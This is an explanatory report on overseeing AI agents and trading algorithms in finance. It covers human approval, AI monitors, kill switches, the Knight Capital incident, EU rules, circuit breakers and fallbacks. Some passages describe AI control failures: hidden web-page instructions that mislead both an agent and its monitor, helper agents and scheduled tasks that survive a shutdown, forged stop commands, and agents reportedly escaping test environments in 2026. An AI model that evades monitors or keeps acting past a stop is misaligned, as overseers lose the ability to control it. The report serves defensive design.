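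A decline rate can also stay at 2% while the engine declines the wrong people. The bank can catch some of these faults by also watching the inputs, such as the share of payments for which a device lookup returned nothing. Citigroup's order-entry system gave such a signal when its soft block for baskets above $100 million showed a message that it could not find the total value because market data was missing. The trader could override that message along with the others.

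### Human approval as a control

The FSB's June draft gives examples of the approval triggers that firms should set under its October guidance. A firm could require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, or any step outside the agent's original task. It could also deny agents direct access to payment systems and have a person make each payment. According to the draft, having a person approve every decision suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims.

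Whether approval can work depends largely on the payment value that triggers it. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a day for a company (all figures here are invented). If payments above £5,000 need approval, staff receive 300 a day and need ten hours to review them at two minutes each. If the threshold is £500, they receive 2,500 and need 83 hours, a full day's work for twelve people. The workload alone seems to justify Breeden's doubt that a person can approve everything an agent does.

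Keeping approvers attentive is a harder problem. If one payment in 500 is wrong, an employee who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time. People tend to accept what a machine proposes, which is called automation bias. This tendency grows when the machine is usually right and when requests are repeated. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but doctors who habitually dismiss irrelevant warnings can also miss an important one.

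The draft advises firms to investigate employees who always approve an agent's recommendations. But a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because an agent that is nearly always right should nearly always be approved. A better test is to plant some payments that are known to be wrong and are blocked from ever being paid. If an employee catches 14 of 20, the firm can estimate that they catch roughly 70% of such errors. The draft also suggests rewarding people for the quality of their oversight decisions, which a firm could measure with the same test.

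Approvers need information that does not come from the agent. Citigroup's trader compared 58 million with 58 million, but both numbers came from the same mistaken entry. An employee who reads an agent's summary of a payment has a similar problem, because a misled agent will probably write a misleading summary. The approval screen should take the payee and the amount directly from the payment instruction and show how often the company has paid that account.

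A trigger based on payment value also misses payments below its threshold. An agent that makes 300 payments of £4,900 to one new account sends £1.47 million without anyone's approval. The trigger should count the total paid to each recipient, and the agent still needs a hard daily limit.

The most useful requests for approval are probably those that are rare and change what the agent can do later, such as adding a payee, raising a limit or connecting a new tool. An employee can spend ten minutes on each of five such requests a day. The company's software can then handle ordinary payments within the limits people have approved.

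### One AI watching another

When people can't watch everything, a firm can have another AI system do it. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the oversight advice in the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft partly to the limits of human review at scale. The FSB accepts that machines may have to do some of the monitoring, but says the firm and its staff remain accountable. In one arrangement it describes, an AI system raises alerts and people respond to them.

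How well this works depends on how many alerts are real. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent makes 100,000 payments a day and 100 of them are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad payments but also flags 1% of the good ones, so staff receive 90 real alerts and 999 false ones. About 92% of their work is clearing good payments, so the problem of attention returns.

Two systems may also miss the same bad payments. If a second monitor misses 10% of them, and its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first, only one of the 100 bad payments gets past both. But if it misses eight of the ten that the first one missed, eight get through. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models' mistakes are far from independent. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same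 wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. The tests were general and did not involve payments, so the 60% figure does not apply directly to a bank's monitor, but the results suggest that buying the monitor from another supplier is not enough to prevent shared mistakes.

Two systems can also fail together because they read the same material. If a hidden instruction on a web page misleads an agent, a monitor that reads the same page may follow it too. A monitor that reads only the agent's written reasons relies on an account that may not describe what happened.

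A firm can choose a monitor that works differently from the agent, as well as one from a different supplier. A simple program that counts payments to new accounts, using the payment system's own data, never reads web pages, so instructions hidden in them can't mislead it. But it also can't detect that an agent has misread an invoice, which a language model might. A simple program and a language model therefore complement each other better than two language models would.

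The monitor should be able to block a payment, lower a cap or call a person, but not approve an exception or raise a cap. Then a criminal who fools both the agent and the monitor still can't take more than the hard limit allows. If the monitor crashes, the agent's caps should fall automatically until the monitor is running again, because otherwise an attacker's easiest first step would be to crash it.

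## Stopping a faulty model

A hard cap limits how much a faulty agent can spend, but the fault remains until a person or another program stops the software. The American broker Knight Capital had no firm-wide cap that could block orders when its trading software developed a fault on 1 August 2012. The software kept trading for about 45 minutes while staff searched for the cause, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

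### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had traded enough shares for a customer. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would then keep sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

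In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and no second person checked the work.

From about 8:01 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth sent one order after another. That morning, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order.

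Senior employees saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router stayed connected to the exchanges. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new customer orders now activated it there as well, even though undoing a recent update is often a sensible repair.

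By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault.

### Harm as a rate multiplied by a delay

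Suppose a fault starts at time zero and the last bad order or payment takes effect at time *T*. If the software does harm at a steady rate *r*, the total by then is *r* × *T*. Four delays make up *T*: detecting the fault, deciding to stop the software, disabling it, and clearing whatever it has already sent. The firm then has to pay for unwinding, *U*, which for a broker means closing the unwanted positions. Therefore

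harm = *r* × (*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(disable) + *t*(clear)) + *U*.

In an invented example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers starts sending £30,000 a minute to the wrong accounts. An alarm sounds after four minutes. Staff take 20 minutes to agree on a stop and one minute to carry it out, and payments already in the queue keep leaving for another five. At worst, the company sends out £900,000 in those 30 minutes, not counting the cost of getting the money back. Halving the time before the alarm sounds would save £60,000, while letting the employee on duty decide alone within two minutes would save £540,000.

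At Knight, too, detection took almost no time, and staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to diagnose the fault. A firm that buys a better alarm but keeps a slow decision process may therefore gain very little.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, but a stop after five minutes would probably have cost far less than the $51 million this average suggests. Knight lost its money on the positions it had built up, so the cost of unwinding them depended on their size. A firm can sell a small holding near the market price, but selling a billion dollars' worth pushes the price down. Knight's own trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

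The table compares the average with a simple alternative, which assumes for illustration that the positions grow steadily and that the percentage lost in closing them is proportional to their size. The loss then grows with the square of the elapsed time.

| Time of the stop | Loss at a constant $10.2 million a minute | Loss if it grows with the square of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
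| 15 minutes | $153 million | $51 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $204 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

Under the second assumption, the last five minutes alone cost about $97 million. The true loss curve is unknown, and the pace of trading was not steady, because the failed repair let the fault spread to more servers. If the servers shared the orders evenly, that spread could have made the trading up to eight times as fast. The average therefore understates both the value of stopping early and the cost of hesitating late in an incident.

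### Where a stop can act

A kill switch stops a system's activity at once, but a system has several parts, and stopping one can leave the others running.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Open orders | Orders that have not yet found a buyer or seller | An algorithm that sends new ones |
| Credentials | New orders and payments under that identity | Payments already accepted; helpers with other credentials |
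| The agent's process | Planning and new tool calls | Open orders, scheduled tasks, other agents |
| The model version | New decisions by that version | Decisions in the queue; faults in the version that replaces it |
| The trading venue | The firm's orders on one exchange | The same algorithm on other exchanges |
| The payment network | Payments through that network | Other networks; anything the agent does without paying |

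No stop in the table reverses a completed trade or payment.

It is usually safest to block new orders from leaving the firm, then cancel the open orders, and only then work on the software, which is where Knight's staff started. If an algorithm sends 50 orders a second and staff cancel its open orders ten seconds before they shut it down, it can send 500 new ones in between. If they shut it down first, its old orders stay on the exchange with nobody adjusting their prices, and faster traders can take advantage of any that are out of date. Many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's orders automatically when its connection drops.

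Revoking credentials can take time to stop an agent. Many services issue an access token that works for a fixed period, and some accept it until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. If the supplier-payment agent's token lasts 15 minutes, revoking it might have no effect for 15 minutes, which could cost up to £450,000. The bank can shorten the token's life or check every payment against a live list of revoked permissions, though the check slows each payment slightly.

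Replacing the model version takes the most care, because the firm has to know that the replacement works. A lender can return to last month's credit model in seconds, but not if its updated database no longer supplies an input that the old model needs. At Knight, the older configuration itself contained the defect. A firm should therefore treat the replacement as a repair and make it after stopping the faulty model, when a mistake can no longer reach customers or the market. The fallback plan should specify what handles the work in the meantime.

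### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, headed *Kill functionality*, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues to which it is connected. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The article also requires the firm to identify the source of each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything.

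In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told firms that they may combine switches with written procedures suited to their systems instead of connecting every system to a single button. A single decision must still be able to lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures, because withdrawing every order at once can disrupt the market.

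This is a sensible reading, but it makes the written procedure as important as the software. The software company Trading Technologies describes the controls it offers to help firms comply in a manual for its trading platform. A risk administrator can disable trading for the whole company, one user or one account. Traders can cancel open orders from their order book. To stop a running algorithm, a trader uses a separate screen, which can delete one algorithm or all of that trader's at once. The manual lists these as separate tasks, so one decision may require three actions by two people. A firm needs to rehearse them together, ideally when the usual administrator is away.

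Article 12 alone would not have saved Knight. It covers unexecuted orders, and most of the harm at Knight came from orders that were executed almost immediately. Cancelling the rest would have helped little while the router kept sending new ones. The regulation's other controls, such as the throttle on repeated executions, address that problem more directly.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Firms that use such a system must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. These duties are among those postponed until December 2027 for credit and insurance systems.

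The two laws require different kinds of stop. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to stop orders very quickly, while Article 14 applies to the whole system and doesn't specify a speed. Article 14 also adds the idea of a safe state, which trading law largely lacks. A credit engine, for example, might reach a safe state by finishing its current application and sending no more letters. Neither stop requirement covers a bank's fraud engine or an agent that pays suppliers, so the firm has to design those stops without a specific rule to follow.

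### Who may press it, and on what evidence

The supplier example shows the value of letting a single employee decide. That employee also needs to know how sure to be. Suppose a needless stop costs *C* per minute in lost business, a fault costs *L* per minute if it continues, and the probability of a fault is *p*. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

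If a needless stop costs the company £2,000 a minute and a fault left running costs £30,000 a minute, the employee should stop the agent once the chance of a fault is above about 6%. Waiting until the cause is clear would be a serious mistake, but people in this position often wait because colleagues will notice an unnecessary stop and may never know how much a timely one saved. A written rule that protects employees from blame for reasonable false stops would cost very little.

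By the same calculation, stopping an algorithm can be the wrong choice. Suppose a firm owns €100 million of shares and an algorithm sells futures to offset a fall in their price. If the firm stops the algorithm before it has sold any futures, and the market falls by 3%, the firm loses €3 million that the futures would have covered. Stopping such an algorithm needlessly might cost more than the suspected fault. If *C* is £60,000 a minute and *L* is still £30,000, the employee should be at least 67% sure there is a fault before stopping it. A good switch therefore has a setting that lets the firm reduce its risk but not add to it. This setting would also help a firm in Knight's situation, which needs to close billions of dollars of positions and cannot do so if every connection to the market is off.

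The 2017 regulation requires that compliance staff can always use the switch or reach someone who can, but it does not say who should press it. Their independence is useful, because a trader whose bonus depends on a strategy has a reason to keep it running. But compliance staff may not be watching when a system fails, so the person on duty should have the same authority. It makes sense to let one person stop a system but require more than one to restart it, because a false stop usually costs less than restarting a system that is still faulty.

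An automatic trigger removes most of the delay in deciding whether to stop a model. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have acted within about a second at that pace. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded a profit and loss limit. The SEC also noted that Knight lacked a simpler check, which was to compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it.

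Agents need automatic triggers even more, because any warning may be very short. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, describes agents that drift towards a violation through small, seemingly sensible steps. It cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. If an agent takes five seconds per step (an invented figure), that leaves 15 to 20 seconds, enough for a program to suspend a permission but not for an employee to read the log and telephone a manager.

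A firm can learn its own delays only through drills, in which it can measure how long people take to detect a fault, decide to stop the model and disable it, and how much stays in the queue. Drills also carry risks. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster test, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that one system but did not broadly review its controls against erroneous orders.

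Better evidence from real incidents may come from Britain. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA confirmed in October that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports would be much more useful to other firms if they gave each of the four delays, not just the total loss.

### Agents and tasks that survive the stop

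Ending a conventional trading algorithm's process usually stops its activity, but an AI agent's work may continue because the agent has started other agents, scheduled a later task or asked an outside service to continue without it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with tests of AI agents, warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity. A common cause is software that restarts crashed programs and cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a failure.

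The paper proposes a shutdown controller that keeps a record of every agent, program and task connected to the original one. When the conditions for a stop are met, the controller cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. The agents must not be able to change the records or the controller. If another program has already used an agent's output to start further work, the firm may have to stop that work too.

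Suppose the supplier-payment agent has three helpers. The controller lists them and starts stopping them one by one, but the third launches a fourth before it is stopped. The controller must therefore block the creation of new agents and tasks first, and check at the end that there has been no activity for a while. *Safe AI Evaluation* acknowledges that if the controller cannot tell which tasks belong to the faulty agent, it has to stop unrelated ones as well. Knight had a similar problem because the account with the unwanted positions also held positions from other sources, and staff could not quickly establish where the new ones came from. The case identifier that helps an investigator months later would also let the controller stop fewer unrelated tasks on the day.

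Another approach is to revoke the agents' permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, describes an arrangement in which every helper's credential derives from the main agent's, so that revoking the original invalidates all the others. Without this arrangement, somebody may have to act against each helper separately. It works even if the firm doesn't know how many helpers exist, but it fails if a helper has a credential from elsewhere, such as a password in an old configuration file, or if a service doesn't check for revocations. The two approaches compensate for each other's weaknesses fairly well, and a firm whose agents can move money should probably have both.

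In 2026, AI agents at more than one developer escaped their test environments, so the control that stops an agent has to be out of the agent's reach. A gateway between the agent and the payment system meets this requirement if the agent has no permission to change the gateway's settings. A prompt instruction to halt on request is no more reliable than one to limit spending. *The Law of Stop* also concludes that the control must be out of the agent's reach, and adds that a law cannot create a reliable stop by requiring one.

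Suppliers have begun to sell such controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that a hardware design by the chip company NVIDIA monitors agents from a separate protected area, and that NVIDIA says it can isolate an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary. Even if that claim is correct, the speed helps only with a clear breach that a machine can recognise. If an agent pays the wrong supplier through a permitted channel, detecting the error and deciding how to respond will still take minutes.

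A stop command is also dangerous if anyone can use it. *The Law of Stop* notes that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it or whether the sender has the right to intervene. A criminal who can fake the command could switch off a bank's fraud engine just before sending stolen money through it, or halt a rival's trading and profit from its absence. They might also set off an automatic stop with false data. The firm can require a signed command from a short list of people and record each use. But the check has to run on separate equipment, or the fault that makes the stop necessary could also prevent staff from proving who they are.

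### When a supplier hosts the model

A bank that rents its model from a supplier cannot shut the model down, but it can stop sending it cases and block its outputs. The bank should keep the controls for both on its own systems. If the supplier also runs the agent, the agent may continue tasks after the bank has closed its connection, using permissions that the supplier has stored. The bank then has to revoke those permissions itself, and its contract should require the supplier to stop the remaining tasks and confirm that it has done so.

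The supplier can also stop the model when the bank would rather keep it running. If forty banks rent the same fraud model and the supplier withdraws it over a fault that affects one of them, all forty need a replacement at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) links growing AI capabilities to deeper interconnections through common technologies and providers. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank also concluded from recent outages of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that financial firms should not rely on a single provider of critical software. If a firm's kill switch runs on the same cloud as the agent, an outage that cuts off the firm's access may disable the switch while orders at the exchange stay open.

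British law lets regulators supervise suppliers that are critical to the financial system. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported in April 2026 that regulators had not yet used these powers, to the annoyance of the Treasury Committee's chair. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions on which suppliers to include by the end of the year. Until then, a bank's power to make a supplier stop a faulty model depends largely on its contract, and small banks have little bargaining power.

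### A switch for the whole market

A firm can stop its own model, but not other firms' models that react to the same news. In June, Breeden mentioned market-wide guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" as a question for simulations to explore, but she did not propose a design. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted an AI kill switch. In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

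Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. Firms called market makers provide it by constantly offering to buy and sell at prices set by their algorithms. A switch that stops all algorithms would therefore remove most of the buyers from a falling market. US regulators found that during the crash of May 2010, many automated traders paused as prices fell, each for its own understandable reasons, and liquidity then disappeared in many individual stocks. An official order to stop all algorithms at once could have a similar effect.

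The same crash also provides the best argument for a market-wide stop. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago futures exchange halted trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. The halt applied to everybody, so nobody had to sell while others could not buy. It also gave traders a moment to reconsider, though five seconds is a long time only for an algorithm.

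A switch for AI alone would be harder to build. European exchanges require their members to mark orders that come from algorithms, but the mark does not show whether the algorithm contains a language model or a decades-old formula. An AI-only switch might also make a fall in prices worse if it removed the agents that were buying along with those that were selling. It would probably stop few orders for now. In the survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but according to Legal 500, most of these agents support decisions that people make and carry out.

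### China's circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016 and suspended it after the fourth trading day. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If the move reached 7%, trading ended for the day.

On the first day, the index fell by 5% and trading stopped. When it resumed, investors hurried to sell before a second halt could stop them. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that the index's loss reached 7% in seven minutes, while trading volumes rose to their highest of the day. On Thursday, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016), the first halt began at 9:42 and the market closed for the day around 10:00. Because the first halt lasted 15 minutes, investors could trade for about three minutes before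 the second.

The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but its negative effect had outweighed its positive effect. There were other causes, including a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders that was about to expire, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. BOFIT also notes that the same thresholds would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, so they were very low for such a volatile market.

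Economists call the rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, analyse it with a mathematical model of a market in which volatility and trading activity rise sharply as the price approaches the level at which trading stops. The higher volatility makes a halt more likely. In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. Researchers who have studied the Chinese data disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred there. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

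The United States has a similar circuit breaker, but its thresholds are farther apart. It pauses trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% and again after 13%, and ends trading for the day after a fall of 20%. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the first threshold halted trading on four days, but the market never reached the second. After the first halt, the market could fall another six percentage points before the next one, compared with two in China. The comparison is inconclusive because the two markets had different investors and different shocks, and Chen himself asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many American pauses were necessary. Still, it suggests that the problem in China was more likely the narrow gap between thresholds than the use of halts.

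Agents could make the magnet effect stronger. Every agent can read a published threshold, and one trying to limit losses has good reason to sell just before trading stops. If many agents decide to do so within seconds, the halt comes faster than it did in China. If the threshold were secret or random, agents would not know what level to sell ahead of, but investors would not know when they might be unable to sell, and anyone who discovered the threshold could profit. Limits on each firm's total exposure avoid this problem because they differ between firms and other traders cannot see them.

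It is not known whether agents would really behave this way. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, started *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to help find out. In a simulated market, the project compares language-model agents that manage portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules. According to the project overview, its subjects include the drivers of similar behaviour, the effects of that behaviour under stress and possible interventions. The partners have not yet published any results.

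A smaller experiment suggests that the type of software matters a great deal. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues let simulated investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. One group used Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which action earns the most. All of these investors withdrew, even when good economic conditions gave them no reason to. Investors based on language models never withdrew in good conditions, but were unpredictable in middling ones. A market-wide circuit breaker designed for investors who all act alike might therefore suit the first group but be nearly irrelevant to the second. However, the experiment was a stylised game with no exchange or circuit breaker, so it does not show what either group would do as a trading halt approached.

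### Withdrawing access to payments

The Bank Underground post, which Peter Denton of the Bank's payments division wrote in a personal capacity, proposes stopping agents that buy things by withdrawing their access to banks and card networks. This would act as a "de facto 'kill switch'" wherever the software is running. Denton's list of possible rules includes registering the wallets that agents control, capping their payments and giving an authority the power to cut agents off in high-risk situations. The authority can restore access later, so a mistaken stop does less lasting damage than many other measures.

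The other parts depend on registration. If an unregistered agent uses a customer's password, a network trying to block the agent would either miss it or block the customer too. Signed mandates and separate agent identities would solve much of this problem for honest users. Criminals would not register their agents, so banks would still have to recognise those agents by their behaviour.

Denton responds to the objection that agents can pay in cryptocurrency by arguing that most economic activity still passes through the regulated system, and that authorities can watch the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. This reply is fair for an agent that needs to pay rent or hire workers, but weaker for one that buys data or computing power from another agent, because both can keep their earnings in cryptocurrency and never exchange them.

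The main problem is that cutting off a faulty model would also stop many agents that work correctly. Suppose a million customers use shopping and bill-paying agents built on the same model, and an update makes one in a thousand of them buy the wrong things. Cutting off the model's agents would stop 1,000 faulty ones and 999,000 that work, including some that were about to pay the rent. Denton himself mentions an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user first, and nobody would want a payment network to respond to that by blocking everyone's agent.

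A cap is a more proportionate response. The networks could lower every affected agent's limit to £20 a payment, let regular bills to known payees through, and ask customers to confirm the rest. That would slow the harm within seconds and leave time to find the faulty agents. Complete withdrawal would then be a last resort, used when agents are moving large sums and nobody can tell which are faulty.

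An agent that has lost payment access can still delete files, send messages or place trades through an account that is already funded. A payment network's operator also cannot tell whether a trading algorithm is hedging or out of control. Withdrawing payment access therefore works best against an agent whose owner is unknown or unwilling to stop it. A bank that runs its own agent has faster and more targeted controls, as long as someone on duty has permission to use them.

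## After the stop: fallback, reversal, compensation and restart

By the time an employee stops the supplier-payment agent, up to £900,000 is already in the wrong accounts, and the suppliers who should have received it are still unpaid. The company has to recover what it can, pay its suppliers another way and decide when to restart the agent. A bank or lender in the same position also has to find the customers it harmed.

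### Money and shares that have already moved

Cancelling open orders leaves a trading firm with everything it has already bought, which is why Knight Capital lost so much. Suppose a firm stops a looping algorithm and is left with €20 million of unwanted shares (all figures are invented). Selling them within ten minutes might push the price down by 2% and cost €400,000. Selling them over a day might cost only 0.3%, or €60,000, but if the shares typically move by 2% in a day, the firm could easily lose another €400,000 while it waits. The firm can sell index futures immediately to protect itself against a general market fall, then sell the shares slowly. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, but that rarely helps a firm whose algorithm bought at the market price.

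Payments can be even harder to reverse. Payment Expert's *SEPA Instant payments* (2026) describes euro transfers that arrive in under ten seconds at any time. EU law now requires most banks in the euro area to offer them. The European Payments Council, which runs the scheme, no longer sets a maximum amount, although each bank may set its own.

The sender's bank can ask for the money back through a procedure called a recall. According to Oracle's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a manual for banking software, only the sender's bank can start one, and only for a duplicate payment, a technical fault or fraud. It has ten banking business days to do so for duplicates and technical faults. An agent that paid the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A recall is also only a request, and Oracle's *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer* provides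 for a negative response. If the agent confused two genuine suppliers, the company will probably get its money back or deduct it from the next invoice, but a criminal can empty the account within minutes.

Reimbursement rules mostly protect people robbed or tricked by criminals. In Britain and the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most consumers tricked by a fraudster into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. A large company whose own agent made the payments has little chance of a refund under either rule. The British scam rule is also written for cases where a person is deceived, so it is unclear whether it covers a customer whose agent was deceived.

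The company's best protection is to delay payments that aren't urgent. Suppliers won't notice a ten-minute delay, for example, although a shopper at a till will. Suppose the company holds every supplier payment for ten minutes in a queue that staff can empty. In the supplier example, £30,000 a minute went to the wrong accounts for 30 minutes, because staff disabled the agent after 25 minutes and payments already on their way kept leaving for another five. With the hold, only the payments from the first 15 minutes would have left, so the loss would have been £450,000 (15 × £30,000) instead of £900,000. If the employee on duty had decided within two minutes of the alarm, staff would have emptied the queue after seven minutes, before any payment left.

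### What takes over

A fallback is the simpler process that replaces a stopped model.

| Fallback | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | Where the old version lacks the fault and still receives the data it needs | It doesn't recognise recent kinds of fraud |
| Simple written rules | Payments, for a few hours | They block many honest customers or miss much of the fraud |
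| A manual queue | Loan applications and a few large payments | Staff can't keep up with large volumes |
| Refusing everything | New trades that the firm does not need to make | Customers can't pay their rent |

Returning to an older model does not always work. The FSB warns in its June draft that recovery and rollback can be "challenging (or impossible)" for some forms of AI. A model that keeps learning from new data has no earlier version to return to unless somebody saved one. An agent may have stored notes from its past work, and if the fault corrupted those notes, an older version that reads them will repeat the mistakes.

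A manual queue needs far more people than most plans assume. A bank that processes 200 payments a second and refers 1% of them to staff creates two cases a second, or 7,200 an hour. An analyst who spends five minutes on each case clears 12 an hour, so the bank needs 600 analysts working at once. To cover nights and weekends, it would have to employ nearly five times as many.

A bank with 40 analysts on duty, each taking five minutes per case, can clear 480 cases an hour. After the first hour, 6,720 cases are left over, and the last customer in the queue will wait another 14 hours. To avoid this backlog, the bank can refer only one payment in 1,500, and it needs a rule for choosing which payments to refer. Because a transfer takes only ten seconds, the bank also has to refuse or delay each referred payment before an analyst reviews it.

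Manual review is much more realistic for credit, because an applicant can wait a few days for a loan. A lender with 2,000 applications a day needs 100 underwriters if each handles 20, and it may have to manage with fewer. Refusing everyone would be worse than making them wait, because the lender would owe each applicant an accurate reason, and a model outage is unrelated to the applicant's credit. The lender should stop taking new applications instead.

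Simple rules can also be unfair. If a bank blocks all transfers abroad while its fraud engine is down, the block will mainly affect customers who support relatives in other countries. The bank should test the rule on past payments before an outage, and it also needs to record each decision made under the fallback.

### Letting fraud through or blocking honest customers

A bank that stops its fraud engine without a replacement has to let every payment through or block them all. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and costs £300 on average (these figures are again invented). At 200 payments a second, letting everything through costs £216,000 an hour, while blocking everything stops about 719,000 honest payments. Blocking is cheaper only if each wrong block costs less than about 30 pence, which seems unlikely when some of those customers are trying to buy a train ticket or pay a landlord.

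Letting payments through may be reasonable for the first half hour but reckless by the evening, because criminals may have noticed by then. If they send ten times as many fraudulent payments, the loss rises to £2.16 million an hour and the break-even cost of a wrong block rises to about £3.

A rule that blocks only the riskiest payments does much better than either extreme. Suppose 2% of payments are for more than £200 and go to someone the customer has never paid, and these account for 80% of the money lost to fraud. Blocking only these would prevent £172,800 of the original £216,000 in fraud losses and affect 14,400 payments an hour instead of 720,000.

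The bank also has a reason to block too many payments. It often has to refund customers for fraud, while they usually bear the cost of a blocked rent payment. A bank that counts only its own losses will choose a stricter fallback than its customers would want.

Both kinds of harm occurred in one incident in late August 2025. The BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* cites a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that PayPal's scam filter had failed and the company had sent banks unchecked direct debits along with legitimate ones. Several banks then stopped PayPal payments. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze 'billions' in transactions* reports that online merchants and customers faced delayed payments as a result.

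The newspaper put the blocked payments at about €10 billion. The Paypers notes that the newspaper did not specify its sources and that a banker gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions of euros to billions. PayPal gave a firmer figure in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), where its finance chief said the disruption had taken 1.5 percentage points off the quarter's growth in transaction margin (roughly, what PayPal keeps from payments after their direct costs), mostly through provisions for losses. That figure does not include what the delays cost merchants.

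### When a supplier withdraws the model

A firm may need its fallback even when its own model works perfectly. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The company disputed the reasons but complied. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

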